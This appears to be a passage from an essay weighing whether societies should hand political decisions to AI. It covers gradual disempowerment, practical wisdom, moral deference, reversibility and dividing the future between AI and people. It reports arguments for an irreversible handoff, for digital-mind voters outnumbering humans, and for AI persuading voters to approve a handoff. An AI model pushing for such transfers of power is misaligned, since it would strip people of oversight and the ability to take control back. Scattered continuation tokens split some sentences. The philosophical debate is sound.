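A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Skills may also fade before AI can replace them. If students expect AI to take over ecology, fewer will study it and the ministry will train fewer recruits, so it will have to turn to AI sooner.

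On this argument, skill alone doesn't protect anyone, because a government doesn't need an excellent ecologist if an AI does her work for less. People have to remain necessary, for instance because the law requires human approval for a gene drive release. Such a law has an effect only if the official is skilled enough to judge the plan, since otherwise she will approve whatever the AI proposes.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more such a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that give up AI's benefits may lose power to countries that don't.

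The best reply from Bentham's Bulldog is that these dangers come from handing power to the wrong systems. A virtuous AI would look after people whether or not it needed them, as parents look after a baby. This argument works only if the virtuous AI itself holds the power, and not a company or government that can retrain it. Kulveit and colleagues add that an economy can drift away from what people want even if each AI in it does exactly what its owner asks.

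Institutions also may not abandon people as soon as they stop needing them. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that accounts of such disempowerment assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while firms still needed human workers, people would keep much of their influence.

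### Wisdom that people get by using it

Philosophers who follow Aristotle argue that people have reason to keep making their own judgements, however institutions behave. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis, is the ability to weigh the details of a situation and see what to do. People acquire it by making such judgements, and on his view living well consists largely in using it. If he is right, people could lose an important part of living well even if AI made every decision more fairly than they would.

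Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, sentenced a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun after losing his job and panicking about how he would feed his family. She gave him eleven months, which was less than the legal minimum, and let him go out to work during the day. When a higher court insisted on the minimum, she imposed it and then resigned. A sentencing rule had replaced her judgement, and an AI could do the same even if its sentences were much better than the rule's.

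People might also lose this ability in more areas of life than they expect. If they weigh particulars less at work, they may get worse at it as parents and neighbours, though nobody has shown this yet. The scholar Charles Ess expects deskilling to lead to "no-skilling", where the chances to acquire practical wisdom disappear.

Under this argument, other people suffer from the mistakes decision-makers make while practising. A defendant has more at stake in his sentence than the judge does in her own growth. If the AI's plan for the island would save fifty more people than the minister's, a wise minister would adopt it. The argument is much stronger for decisions that mainly affect the person making them, and people could develop practical wisdom by raising children, settling quarrels or running a village council. Someone can have a great deal of control over her own life without having any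 over her country, as is the case for most people today.

Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, thinks AI need not weaken practical wisdom, even in public decisions. In Yang's view, people have a decisive reason to keep the final say because an AI can't bear moral responsibility. The AI can take over tiring routine work, and people can learn from the cases where it disagrees with them. But a minister can be legally responsible for a decision she has hardly thought about, and as she gets used to agreeing with the AI, she will have fewer disagreements to learn from.

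### Taking moral views on trust

The minister could also keep her power but simply accept the AI's judgment that saving two hundred people a year is worth losing a species of bat. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many find something wrong with it even when the adviser is right.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, compares moral deference with deference about facts. Suppose a woman learns from a friend how far arctic foxes roam, and twenty years later his word is still her only reason for believing it. Nobody would mind. But if, after twenty years, his word were still her only reason for believing that it is wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction, she would seem to have missed something. People expect one another to think about their moral beliefs and make them their own.

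Alison Hills holds that normal adults have strong reasons not to rely on moral testimony, though she allows for exceptions. A person can learn from testimony what is right without understanding why, and she may need that understanding to act for good reasons. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong. If an expert is more likely to be right, refusing to defer can mean risking other people's lives. He thinks deference seems odd because moral feelings are about particular things, such as a child's pain, rather than about doing whatever is right.

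The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes a narrower reply to Hills. Relying on moral testimony may leave people with less than they would ideally have, but that doesn't make it bad, and ignoring good advice doesn't improve their understanding.

Knutzen looks for a position between Hills and Enoch. On this view, people should presume against moral deference, but an urgent decision or a better-placed adviser can outweigh that presumption. Continuing to hold a moral belief on trust is also usually worse than first adopting it that way. If the minister has to decide by spring, she may adopt the AI's view now and think it through afterwards, perhaps with the AI's help. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate, so an AI that explained its reasons and answered her objections could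 give her an understanding that a bare verdict could not.

None of this settles who should have power, because moral deference is about what people believe. A citizen can let an AI decide about the bats and still reason about them herself, or conclude that the AI was wrong. So the argument supports teaching everyone moral reasoning more than it supports keeping people in charge. But if people stop thinking hard about questions they can't influence, it would also be a reason to keep them in charge.

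### Values that nobody can look up

If there are no moral truths to discover, Bentham's Bulldog's plan would have the AI work out which theories people would hold after ideal reflection and give each one seats in an imaginary parliament. For instance, totalism might get 50% of the seats, critical-level theories 20%, and a person-affecting view, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, 30%.

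This assumes that people's reflections would lead to a definite result that an AI could predict. But people may partly create their values by reasoning about them. An islander who has never thought about the bats may have no settled view for an AI to discover. She might reach one conclusion if she first talked to a nurse on a malaria ward, and another if she first spent a night watching the bats feed. If the order in which people heard the arguments moved 15% of the seats from totalism to the person-affecting view, the person-affecting view would hold the most seats. An AI that simulated their reflection would have to choose the order, and so would choose some of their values.

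Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already have reason to do what they would want after reflection. Someone who is unknowingly about to drink poison has a reason not to, because she would put the glass down if she knew. But she already wanted to stay alive, and only lacked a fact she needed to do so. It is less clear that people have a reason now to follow an aim they don't have yet, if a different sequence of arguments would have led them to a different aim.

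A stronger reply is that accidents influence human reflection too, and values will change greatly over the centuries whoever is in charge. An AI could simulate thousands of orders, act on the conclusions reached in nearly all of them, and leave the rest open. That might respect people's values better than chance does. But people would still have to work out the open questions themselves, and those would probably include the ones they cared about most.

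### Consent, and taking power back

Handing decisions to AI would be easier to defend if people had agreed to it and could end it. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing how to operate, but she has to understand what it is for and what could go wrong. A population that had let AI do its political thinking for a generation might vote overwhelmingly for a handoff because its AI recommended one. Given how persuasive AI already is, even a large majority would be weak evidence of informed consent.

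Taking control back from an AI takes more skill than handing it over. People would have to notice that the AI was governing badly, agree to act, and run things without it. If they had an 80% chance of managing each step, they would succeed about half the time. If the chance were 50% for each step, they would succeed only one time in eight. They would also need the AI and whoever owned it to give up control.

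Bentham's Bulldog recommends that an early handoff ideally be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. Bentham's Bulldog also denies that irreversibility is a special objection to AI, because people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods too. That is true, but a handoff is usually harder to reverse than a delay. People who wait a year can usually still hand over, probably to a better AI, whereas people who have handed over become less able to take power back each year they go without practice.

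One route that Bentham's Bulldog favours would make reversal even harder. If governments gave digital minds political rights, digital voters might soon outnumber human ones. If there were a thousand for every person, humans would have only about 0.1% of the vote, even if they all voted the same way. Taking the vote away from digital minds would be the kind of disenfranchisement Bentham's Bulldog wants to prevent. Critics also fear that a company could win elections by making millions of copies of an AI it controls. Bentham's Bulldog would restrict who may build such systems, or require AI models from several developers to agree on a plan.

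Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that a handoff to AI would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives and that few people object to keeping children from voting. Democratic participation may matter only because it leads to better decisions. And if digital minds came to outnumber people by billions to one, their welfare could outweigh people's loss of control. But voters can remove their representatives and children eventually get the vote, whereas people could not regain control after an irreversible handoff.

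Governments could require AI's authority to lapse every ten years unless people renewed it. People could then end it without organising a revolt. But if they could no longer run hospitals or power grids without AI, they would have to renew its authority however badly it had governed.

### Sharing the future

Several proposals give AI some of the important decisions and leave people the rest. In Greenblatt's plan, for example, AI manages the dangers and people keep the long-run choices about values, but the boundary may be hard to draw. An AI trying to prevent engineered pandemics might decide to monitor every biology laboratory, but how much privacy to give up for safety is a question of values. People could set limits in advance, but they would have to foresee which ones they needed.

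Bentham's Bulldog suggests dividing the future by region. People would keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources, while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so both sides might get most of what they wanted. The Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way alone, so AI would give up very little by leaving the solar system to people. But holding so little would also leave people with almost no power to enforce the agreement. They might also care what AI did far away if it involved great suffering.

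Dividing decisions by subject would be easier to try on a small scale. People on the island could let AI choose where to spray insecticide but still decide for themselves which species to protect. This works best where people agree on the aim and can take back the decisions they gave to AI.

Others would use AI to make people better at deciding. *AI for epistemics* proposes tools for this, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend better forecasting tools and AI output that people can understand. Bentham's Bulldog expects such a partnership to work only until AI is much wiser than people, when giving them a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Past societies would probably have avoided some of their worst moral errors if they had had AI advisers, but still committed others. In the chess comparison, both players want to win, but a political veto also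 protects people whose goals differ from the AI's.

These positions would require very different amounts of human skill. The entries below are inferences from the arguments, because their defenders rarely give numbers.

| Position | Skills to preserve | In whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand off to reflective AI | Testing for hidden aims, judging moral arguments, deciding jointly with AI | Specialists and senior officials, and voters if they are to approve it | Until the handoff |
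| Keep institutions dependent on people | Work that firms and governments can't do without | A large share of workers | As long as AI could replace them |
| Protect practical wisdom | Weighing particulars in real decisions | Everyone | Throughout life, in every generation |
| Avoid lasting moral deference | Understanding moral reasons | Every adult able to reflect | Throughout life, with exceptions for emergencies |
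| Let people form their own values | Reflecting on aims and debating them | Everyone whose values should count | As long as important aims remain open |
| Keep a handoff revocable | Noticing bad government, agreeing to act, running essential services | Most adults for the first two, thousands of specialists for the third | As long as the handoff lasts |
| Let AI manage risks only | Moral and political judgement | Most adults | Until people have made the long-run choices, perhaps for generations |
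| Divide decisions by region or subject | Everything needed to govern the human share | Enough people to govern it, and its voters | Indefinitely |
| Use AI to improve human reasoning | Questioning advice and weighing arguments | Everyone who votes or holds office | Indefinitely |

Under the first position, people could let most of these skills lapse after the handoff, but only if they never wanted their power back. None of the positions requires everyone to keep up specialist skills such as reading chest scans or modelling mosquito populations.

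### Where evidence could change minds

No evidence could settle all of this disagreement. People who accept the same forecasts can still disagree about whether self-government has any value beyond its results, whether a good life requires exercising judgement, and how much future digital minds should count relative to people alive today.

Other parts depend on facts. Bentham's Bulldog's low estimate of human-run futures assumes that people would ignore good moral advice. Researchers could test a modest version of this assumption by giving people moral advice, with or without an explanation, from a source they had good reason to trust, and recording how often they acted on it months later. If the explanation made people much more likely to follow the advice, a future in which people decided with AI's help would look better, and handing decisions to AI would look less necessary.

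Developers could also train several AI systems separately and see whether they reached the same moral conclusions from different starting points. Agreement would make it more plausible that moral reflection leads to definite answers, although the systems might agree only because they had learned from the same books. Persistent disagreement would strengthen the case for letting people work out their own values.

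Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws become. Those figures would show whether people were losing influence. To test whether governments neglect citizens they no longer need, researchers would also have to check whether schooling and political rights declined first where AI replaced the most workers.

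The island could test whether a handoff was reversible by having its people run the clinics, the power supply and the ministry without AI for one month each year, with the systems on standby in case lives were at risk. If the AI had to step in every time, the people could not take power back, even if they still had the legal right to.
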